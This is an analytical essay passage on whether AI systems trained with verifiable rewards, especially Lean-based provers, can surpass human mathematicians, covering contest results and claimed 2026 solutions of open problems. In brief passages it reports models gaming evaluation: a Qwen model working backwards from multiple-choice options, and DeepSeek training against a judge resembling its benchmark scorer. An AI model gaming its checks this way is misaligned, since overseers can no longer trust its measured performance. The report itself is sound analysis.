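The students had nine hours in all, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand. A bad translation does little harm in training, where there are millions of other problems, but in a contest it means solving the wrong problem. The result falls just short of the second test, even though the competitors were school students and the systems had extra time. It is more impressive as evidence about the method, because a system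 that had learned largely from its own checked proofs solved a problem that more than 99% of the contestants failed to solve.

### From single steps to whole proofs

At the 2025 IMO, Google and OpenAI reached gold-level scores with proofs in ordinary language, but other developers continued to use Lean. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic published formal proofs for five of the six problems and that ByteDance solved four. As in 2024, the questions had to be rewritten for the systems.

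Rewriting a problem in a formal language can change how hard it is. All five non-geometry problems at the 2025 IMO asked contestants to determine something, such as the smallest constant in the function problem. If the formal statement includes that constant, 4, a system only has to find the proof. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published his own Lean versions and argued that systems starting from formal problems should all use the same ones. He wrote that developers who didn't would deserve criticism for making their results impossible to compare.

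In newer systems such as ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a language model drafts a whole proof, or a sketch with gaps, and revises it after Lean reports errors. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* that a simple version of this loop, with a search tool for Lean's library, could compete with far more elaborate provers at a fraction of their cost. An error message locates the step that failed, so the model learns much more from a failed attempt than R1-Zero could from a reward of zero.

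The 2025 Putnam was a good test because the problems were new. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned during training to call tools such as Lean, solved 11 of the 12 problems. AxiomProver solved all 12. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver Solves All Problems at Putnam 2025* (2026), an official proctor sent the problems as each part of the exam began, and AxiomProver solved eight by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days.

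Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12, with no training of its own. It runs on the general models Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 (Liu, 2026, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*), so specialised training was no longer necessary at this level. That doesn't mean reinforcement learning was unnecessary, because the general models had been through plenty of it, and their developers may well have included Lean problems.

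The older benchmarks can show little further progress. PutnamBench consists of 672 problems from past Putnam exams, stated in Lean. Requena and colleagues report that AlphaProof scored 56%, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 581 problems, or 86%. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four systems that had solved all 672 by September 2026 with the answers included in the problem statements, and a fifth, Midas Prover, that did so without them. The problems date from 2023 or earlier, so the models' training text may include ordinary-language solutions. Translating such a solution into Lean takes work, but it is easier than finding one.

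Lean-Eval is a more demanding public benchmark of 304 problems. Its organisers at Lean wanted most problems to be out of reach of public models at launch, though they preferred theorems with a known proof. GPT-5.6 solved 112, and Zhang and colleagues raised this to 251 without further training by organising the model's work differently. One copy of the model writes a proof, and another reviews it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Comparator checks the result, and a growing collection of lemmas from accepted proofs helps with later problems. AxiomProver has solved 264, according to the Lean leaderboard. GPT-5.6's jump from 37% to 83% shows how much of a formal prover's score can come from test-time compute and feedback rather than training.

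All six problems of the 2026 IMO now have Lean proofs. Axiom's system was among those that earned full marks in Deedy Das's test, according to AFP, and Axiom also published formal versions of the problems. Zhang and colleagues gave these versions to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3, and Comparator accepted proofs of all six from each. Readers don't have to trust a marker for these proofs, only that the formal statements, which Zhang and colleagues did not write, match the original problems.

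*Magenta* (2026) presents a prover that writes both a Lean proof and a solution in ordinary language. A final judge compares the two and rejects the result if the Lean proof leaves out a substantive part of the argument. The developers still asked a former IMO medallist to mark the 2026 solutions independently.

### What an exact verifier adds to the case against the ceiling

Unlike a verifier with an answer key, Lean can reward the first proof of an unsettled statement, and no expert has to find the method plausible beforehand. This removes from the reward the human judgement that Silver and Sutton blame for the ceiling. People still supply the definitions in Lean's library, most of the starting problems and the language model's pretraining text.

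The computation Lean needs to check a proof depends on the proof's length and intricacy, not on how hard the proof was to find. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in late 2026, and checking it took under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

A proof checker can give an exact verdict at any difficulty, but this helps training only if some attempts succeed. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) measured how often that happens on unsolved problems. Its best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences (9%). A basic agent that alternated between writing and checking solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest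 ones. Success rates this low would be useless without a verifier to separate the correct proofs from the rest.

### Choosing theorems and explaining proofs

Lean accepts a correct proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts one of a deep theorem, so its verification doesn't measure whether a statement is worth proving. A system rewarded for proving statements of its own choice could stick to trivial ones, as a model that writes its own programming problems can. AlphaProof avoided this because its variations were all aimed at solving a problem that people had picked.

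AxiomProver has gone slightly further. It formalised a recent theorem by Lech Mazur on the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of numbers generated by a simple rule. Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. AxiomProver worked out a refinement by itself, giving an explicit lower bound for that proportion, but a person had chosen the theorem and asked for the improvement. In January 2026 Axiom Math wrote that AI was "not there yet" on introducing definitions and building theories of its own.

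Formal proofs can also be very hard to read. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists a 652-line proof of the exam's first problem, which contains 23 smaller theorems and took the program 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. Another problem, whose proof a person would find obvious, took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines. By design, Lean-Eval accepts any correct proof, however hard it is to read.

People therefore still write most of the explanations. In Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom says that its mathematicians write an article to accompany each formal proof and that five leading journals have accepted the results. In October 2026, OpenAI instead released a large collection of mathematical papers written by an internal model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition and citations in future releases. Only some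 of the papers came with Lean proofs, and the notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) warn that some of the unformalised results "could have issues". Even a Lean proof may not cover everything in the paper it accompanies. Qiu and colleagues point to one manuscript in the collection that requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape assembled from triangles, while its Lean version omits the requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation, but a reader who looked only at whether the proof passed Lean's check would miss it.

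## Open problems solved in 2026

An exam cannot meet the third test, because the examiners already know the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that the specialists who wrote them had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a famous unsolved question, and many more were solved before the end of the year. Four of these results show how much the human contribution and the methods of checking varied.

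### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A grid with spacing 1/√65 gives more, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Moving 1 step across and 8 up on this grid covers exactly one unit, as does moving 4 across and 7 up. Counting every direction, each point away from the edge has 16 partners, which makes about 8n pairs.

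Numbers with more such representations give each point more partners, but they also make the grid finer, so points near the edge lose more of those partners. The best balance gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra term in the exponent must shrink towards zero for every arrangement, so that none could keep giving n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0 as n grows.

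OpenAI (2026) describes how its model refuted this. The grid construction uses Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Here 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7i or 8 − i, the two steps in the grid above. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated algebraic number fields, whose richer symmetries produce many more steps of length one. It used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable fields exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well, but their relevance to points in a plane was unexpected.

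For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. With a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, so the gain is negligible at ordinary scales. It still refutes the conjecture because δ does not shrink as n grows. The original question remains partly open because the best upper bound, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3).

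OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, without targeting this one in particular. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the human input as a straightforward query to a chatbot. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, people, AI or a mixture of the two solved roughly 50 Erdős problems in early 2026, and some of the solutions were very short. But the unit distance problem had not stayed open through neglect. The combinatorialist Noga Alon, quoted by OpenAI, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it.

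Most of them also expected the conjecture to be true, and other researchers had found partial evidence for it. A model that only reproduced expert opinion would have predicted that Erdős was right. This resembles Silver's flat-earth scenario, except that the model discovered that the people it had learned from were mistaken. This is easier in mathematics than in physics, because a careful argument can overturn a belief without any new observation.

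### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns several others, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The Jacobian conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant is never zero exactly when the map is reversible near each point. The conjecture therefore claimed that a polynomial map reversible near every point is reversible as a whole.

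On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that this was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post and reports that he had used Anthropic's model Fable 5. The counterexample fits in a few lines:

F(x, y, z) = ( y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y ).

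Baez (2026) explains that the Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, yet F sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo F, because it would have to send one point back to three places. Anyone can check the three points by hand. At the second, xy is −3/2, so both brackets in the first component equal −1/2, and the component is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4. The example also settles every higher dimension, since F can be extended with coordinates that it leaves unchanged, but it does not settle the two-dimensional case.

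A Lean proof appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in Isabelle, a different proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Tao noted that the example was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. F has degree 7, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables can have up to 120 terms, so three such polynomials have up to 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, and F has coefficients as large as 12 when expanded.

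It is harder to say who found the map. The announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map, which could describe many kinds of contribution. The model did not explain why the map works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, can explain which terms appear in it but not their coefficients.

This is also the result that most resembles the problems used in RLVR. A short program can check a proposed map without anyone knowing the answer beforehand, so a developer could in principle reward a model for finding one that passes. It is unknown whether Anthropic trained its model on problems like this.

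### The local smoothing conjecture

When a circular ripple on a pond travels inwards, it can form a very sharp peak at the centre, but the peak soon spreads out again. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves in general focus only briefly, so that the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one.

The conjecture matters because it implies several others, including Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the study of waves, and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though such a set can have zero volume.

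According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the other two conjectures. The key to the proof was an auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

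People did most of their work after that. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups of researchers to understand a result. On their advice, it immediately published both the written proof and the Lean version. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data", which is a fair term for a correct proof that specialists have not yet fully understood.

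For the third test, this result is in some ways better evidence than the counterexamples, because a system might find a counterexample by trying many candidates, whereas a proof in every dimension has to cover infinitely many cases with one argument. It also went beyond what leading specialists had published on the problem in the previous few years.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, at an average rate that mathematicians can predict. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the deviations from that average to the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. He hypothesized that all of them, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if he was right, the count of primes stays as close as possible to its expected value.

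By August 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to solve it but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a proof, which also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a larger family of functions.

The argument grew out of an older proof by Stepanov for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof uses a function that vanishes several times over at certain points, a property called multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, because defining one would be something like differentiating a whole number. In his announcement, Alpöge writes that he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation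 in the real problem. There, operations called theta lifts could each imitate one unit of multiplicity. Claude then proposed chaining √X theta lifts to study the primes up to X, which means 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used. The timeline in his note begins on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, the proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together, and does not show that Claude would have found it alone. The failed attempt earlier in the year suggests that it might not have, at least at that stage.

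Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. A written version had passed 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. He thought it inappropriate to publish that version.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, which removed the usual worry that a formal theorem doesn't mean what its author intended. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement, and dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result. Two of them have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

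Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent checker reported no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

According to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the mathematician Ravi Vakil also posted a human attempt at the problem on the day of Alpöge's announcement. It was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, released a year earlier than planned, and another specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

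Volunteers had shortened the proof by only about 8% by deleting unused code. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein reports that all six checkers he ran accepted it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, adds that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

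Few people, if any, understand the argument yet. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still assumed thirteen statements without proving them. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes* (2026): "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and learn from, which would disqualify this one for now. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it has little bearing on the imitation ceiling, which is a claim about what a system can produce, whether or not people can follow it.

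### How many problems have fallen

These four cases are among many more. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the predicted speed becomes infinite. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

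The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute over credit. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of starting work on the proof after it learned that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation were true, part of the idea would have come from people, and a proof checker could not detect it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own on the day of the Riemann announcement. Torres describes a paper showing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem stands, but the written argument has to be checked separately.

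In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt. Later that month it refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how hard it is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis, so this is another case in which a model's result contradicted a belief widely held among specialists.

OpenAI followed in November with two results on linear programming, the task of finding the best value of some quantity under many simple constraints. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, says they settle the two big open problems in optimization. The constraints define a many-sided shape, and a best value lies at one of its corners. The first result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path along the edges joins any two corners (Kalai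 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*). The second is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The classic simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner. The disproof means that on some shapes even the shortest such path between two corners is very long, so an algorithm that is always efficient must work differently.

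*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025.

The count probably overstates the number of separate achievements, because one proof can resolve several problems. The proof of local smoothing, for example, also settled the restriction and Kakeya conjectures. But even if each breakthrough settled three problems on the list, there would still have been about ten breakthroughs in six months, well above the old record for a full year.

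Among the top 300 problems in the same analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. If anything, the AI systems were slightly more likely than people to prove a conjecture. The comparison was a test of the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. That idea seems plausible because the unit distance, Jacobian and Hirsch results all refute something, and a counterexample is often easy to check.

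The search for elliptic curves of high rank, by contrast, advanced in 2026 through more intensive use of a known method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate the rest. Between August and November 2026, searches that used AI raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that they relied on a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. Mathematicians can check a claimed record from its solutions, so the searches had a verifier, but they did not produce the new idea needed to settle that question.

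### What is known about how the models learned

Yudkowsky in effect credits these results to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his argument that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He adds that earlier results might have involved famous problems that happened to suit AI, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign. This is a good reply to the worry about selection, but it does not show which methods were responsible.

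The companies have disclosed little about how RLVR contributed to these results. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as a new general-purpose reasoning model. It says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or give it a surrounding program to search through proof strategies. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, so RLVR probably played some part. OpenAI has not disclosed the training problems, the share of compute that went into reinforcement learning, or whether learned graders supplied some of the rewards. It said in 2025 that its olympiad model relied on techniques that went beyond verifiable rewards, and the 2026 models may use them too.

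The role of human experts in the training is equally unclear. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores companies on how much they publish, lists OpenAI's instructions to the people who supply its training data as "Not disclosed", so outsiders cannot tell whether mathematicians wrote or graded proofs for the models. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of what reinforcement learning contributed to Claude's mathematics either.

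There is some indirect evidence that reinforcement learning helped. In 2023 Cunningham looked for a question that only a language model could answer and found none. There are now many, and the large increase in reinforcement learning came in between. But models also grew in other ways over that period, and Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* illustrates how hard it is to separate the causes. Yuen tried one of his favourite open problems on GPT-5.5, which made little progress, and about a month later OpenAI sent him a proof. The system that succeeded was evidently better, but it could have had a larger base model, more test-time compute or a better search method.

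A verifier may also have contributed much more during the search for a proof than during training. If a model got only one line of Lean in a million wrong, a proof of 17 million lines would still contain 17 errors on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 24 million. Claude must therefore have used Lean's error messages to correct itself a great many times, which is trial and error against a checker but not necessarily training. In principle, a model trained only by imitation could receive the same feedback. It would probably use that feedback poorly, since RLVR seems to teach models to respond to errors over a long stretch of work, but nobody has published that comparison at this scale.

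Successes alone don't give a success rate. In tests on open Erdős problems, the best formal prover solved only 2.5% of them. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of test-time compute, which is the right kind of experiment. Running the base model on the same test with the same compute would show directly how much the later training contributed.

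### Whether recombining known ideas counts

A defender of the imitation ceiling might reply that these proofs combine things people already knew, and several mathematicians describe them in roughly those terms. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, expects more results in which AI finds unexpected connections and pushes "the existing technical machinery to its limit". Tim Gowers, quoted by Quanta Magazine, notes that the unit distance proof used highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans, though he thinks no human should get credit for the solution.

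Yuen gives the most specific account. His problem was about games in which two players cooperate using shared quantum particles, and how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. In 2016 he proved that it falls at a polynomial rate but left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that, he says, specialists in two other fields probably know "in some collective fashion".

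This proof resembles the pooling of knowledge that Cunningham's model allows an imitator, but it is harder to produce. In his example, the computer combines what people know simply by learning to predict their answers. A proof like this requires guessing which two bodies of knowledge belong together and then carrying out a long argument in which every step holds. Predicting what experts would write about unit distances gives, at best, eighty years of failed attempts and a general expectation that Erdős was right.

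The reply also considerably weakens the defender's position. If an imitator can recombine existing ideas, the ceiling allows a system to solve problems that defeated every specialist for decades, and it no longer offers the reassurance Timothy B. Lee drew from it in 2023. If an imitator cannot, these systems have broken through the ceiling. Dismissing the 2026 results as mere recombination would also mean dismissing much of human mathematics.

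The Riemann proof is closer to the case Silver and Sutton had in mind, in which human raters hold a system back because they cannot see the merit of what it does. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. A panel of specialists would probably have marked the outline down, much as commentators took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, also draws the comparison with move 37. The verifier made the difference because its check did not depend on whether the idea seemed plausible.

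Some of the proofs seem to contain new devices, such as the auxiliary equation for local smoothing and the long chain of theta lifts. Specialists need to study them properly to judge how new they are, and for the Riemann proof that work has barely begun. The defender can still make a narrower claim, that these systems do not invent the concepts and questions around which a field organises itself. None of the four cases tests that claim, because Erdős, Riemann and the other mathematicians who posed the problems had already decided which questions were worth asking.

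## Tasks where no cheap check exists

Nobody has written a verifier for choosing a question worth asking. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a similar limit to its own method. It predicts that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate, but says that developers struggle to build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on them remains an open challenge. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples, followed by only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

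### How people check different kinds of work

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can confirm the answer. That definition covers tasks that are hard to check for different reasons.

| How people find out whether the work is good | Examples | Evidence on models against skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| A program decides quickly and exactly | Contest programs, Lean proofs | OpenAI's system beat all 12 AtCoder finalists in July 2026 |
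| A test decides exactly, but slowly or at high cost | Laboratory experiments, long software projects | OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours |
| Only a reader's judgement decides | Essays, business strategy, choice of research question | Mostly indirect, because the usual benchmarks compare models with each other |
| Events decide, once | Interest rates, a change in tax law | Very hard to collect, because nobody sees what the alternative would have done |

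A slow check limits how much a model can practise. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. If testing each attempt took ten minutes on one computer, 10,000 computers could test them all in under four days. If each attempt needed a day in a laboratory, 1,000 laboratories would need more than 14 years. The obstacle is the time and resources each check takes. Laboratory results could be as exact as computer tests and do not depend on anyone's opinion, so slow checks do not bring back a ceiling at human level. DeepSeek hopes that models will eventually use chemical and biological reagents to validate their own results, much as they now use compilers.

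Models have still made progress on longer work. Besides OpenAI's 46%, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. On a separate, unpublished machine learning problem, it did not reach the final insight in the limited time it had, although the problem probably suited it well because it had a clear measure of success and quick feedback. The samples are small, and the tasks are from computing, where a check takes hours at most.

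For essays and strategy, the main difficulty is disagreement rather than delay. Two experienced editors can rank the same essays differently, and no later event will show which of them was right. An essay also fails if no reader can follow it, whereas Lean can certify a proof that no specialist can follow. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, two widely used benchmarks of open-ended requests, use a third model to pick the better of two models' answers, so a high score does not show how a model compares with a skilled writer.

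An interest-rate decision plays out only once, so if inflation falls after a central bank raises rates, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Finding out, even roughly, whether a policy works 70% of the time rather than 60% takes about 80 comparable cases, and governments rarely have that many. A developer could train a model on thousands of forecasts whose outcomes are now known, but that would reward predicting what happened, which is only part of making good decisions.

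A task's row in the table can change, because it depends partly on how much effort somebody has put into finding a check. A developer can make factual research checkable, though it seems to be a matter of judgement, by asking questions that have short, known answers but take several web searches to answer. By mid-2025 companies had probably trained their search assistants this way.

### What faster progress on well-specified tasks shows

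METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

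The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

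Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the finding applies to more complex real work. More of the same data would not settle the question, because a benchmark needs a way to score answers, and the scoring method can usually supply a training reward too. Researchers can therefore measure progress most precisely on the tasks that developers find easiest to train on. The index would rise whether models were improving at everything or only at what a program can check.

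METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Much research work is ill-specified, such as deciding what to try next. If models were useless at that work, human judgement might become the bottleneck. But researchers could also be getting most of their help from models that write code and run experiments on request, while people still choose the direction. Outsiders can't tell how much models help with the ill-specified work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

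### Whether the skill carries over

Developers would not need a check for every task if practice on checkable tasks also improved a model on the rest. In an online discussion in January 2025, one sceptic doubted this, arguing that being very good at coding does not make a model a genius at booking plane tickets. The sceptic noted that some of o1's benchmark scores had got worse, and expected the method to level off on tasks that have nothing like the rules of Go to judge the result. An earlier critic had reported that OpenAI's reasoning team acknowledged the problem and expected more reinforcement learning to fix it.

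DeepSeek's results from the same month support the sceptic. R1-Zero, which had gone through RLVR alone, won 24.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval and 53.6% on ArenaHard, far below every later version. It also followed explicit instructions less well than its base model. This is not quite a fair test of transfer, because nobody had trained R1-Zero to write for users. The later stages of R1 allow a better test, since the same model went through RLVR and then other kinds of training. The table shows how many points each stage added.

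| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR (Dev1 to Dev2) | +15.0 | +5.7 | −3.8 |
| Copying 800,000 examples (Dev2 to Dev3) | +4.1 | +6.3 | +2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with learned rewards added (Dev3 to R1) | +1.7 | +25.5 | +16.7 |

RLVR raised the mathematics score by 15 points but left scores on the two open-ended benchmarks roughly unchanged. Those scores jumped only when DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness directly, and the gains are weaker evidence of helpfulness than they look. DeepSeek based the reward on another model's verdicts on pairs of answers, using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the model was in effect trained to satisfy a judge much like the one that later scored it.

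Skill sometimes fails to carry over even within one subject. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering. OpenAI's o3 scored 62.9%, down from 69.1%, and a large Qwen model scored 55.6%, down from 69.3%. Some drop is expected, because a lucky guess becomes almost impossible. But the researchers also found that the Qwen model worked backwards from the options when it had them, and made false assumptions without them.

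Copies of one small model were trained on questions about the same topics in different formats. The copy trained on multiple-choice questions scored 34.7% on a multiple-choice test, while the copy that had to write out full mathematical expressions scored 45.5% on the same test. Apparently, the multiple-choice format, though easier to check, had taught a shortcut, while writing out expressions had taught something more general.

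There is also evidence for transfer. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, and its score on hard physics problems rose from 15.6% to 18.8%. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports transfer between less similar tasks. After training on instruction-following with no mathematics data, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and 3.7 to 4.3 points on the 2024 AIME. The AIME gain is little more than one question out of 30. This transfer is also from tasks with a soft check to tasks with an exact one, while the argument depends on transfer in the other direction.

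These gains are small, and nearly all are between fields where answers are right or wrong. I expect a model that learns to reread a question and look for its own mistakes to write somewhat better reports, since parts of any report can be checked, such as the arithmetic, the dates, and whether the conclusion follows. I see less reason to expect these habits to teach it which of two sound reports a reader will find worth finishing.

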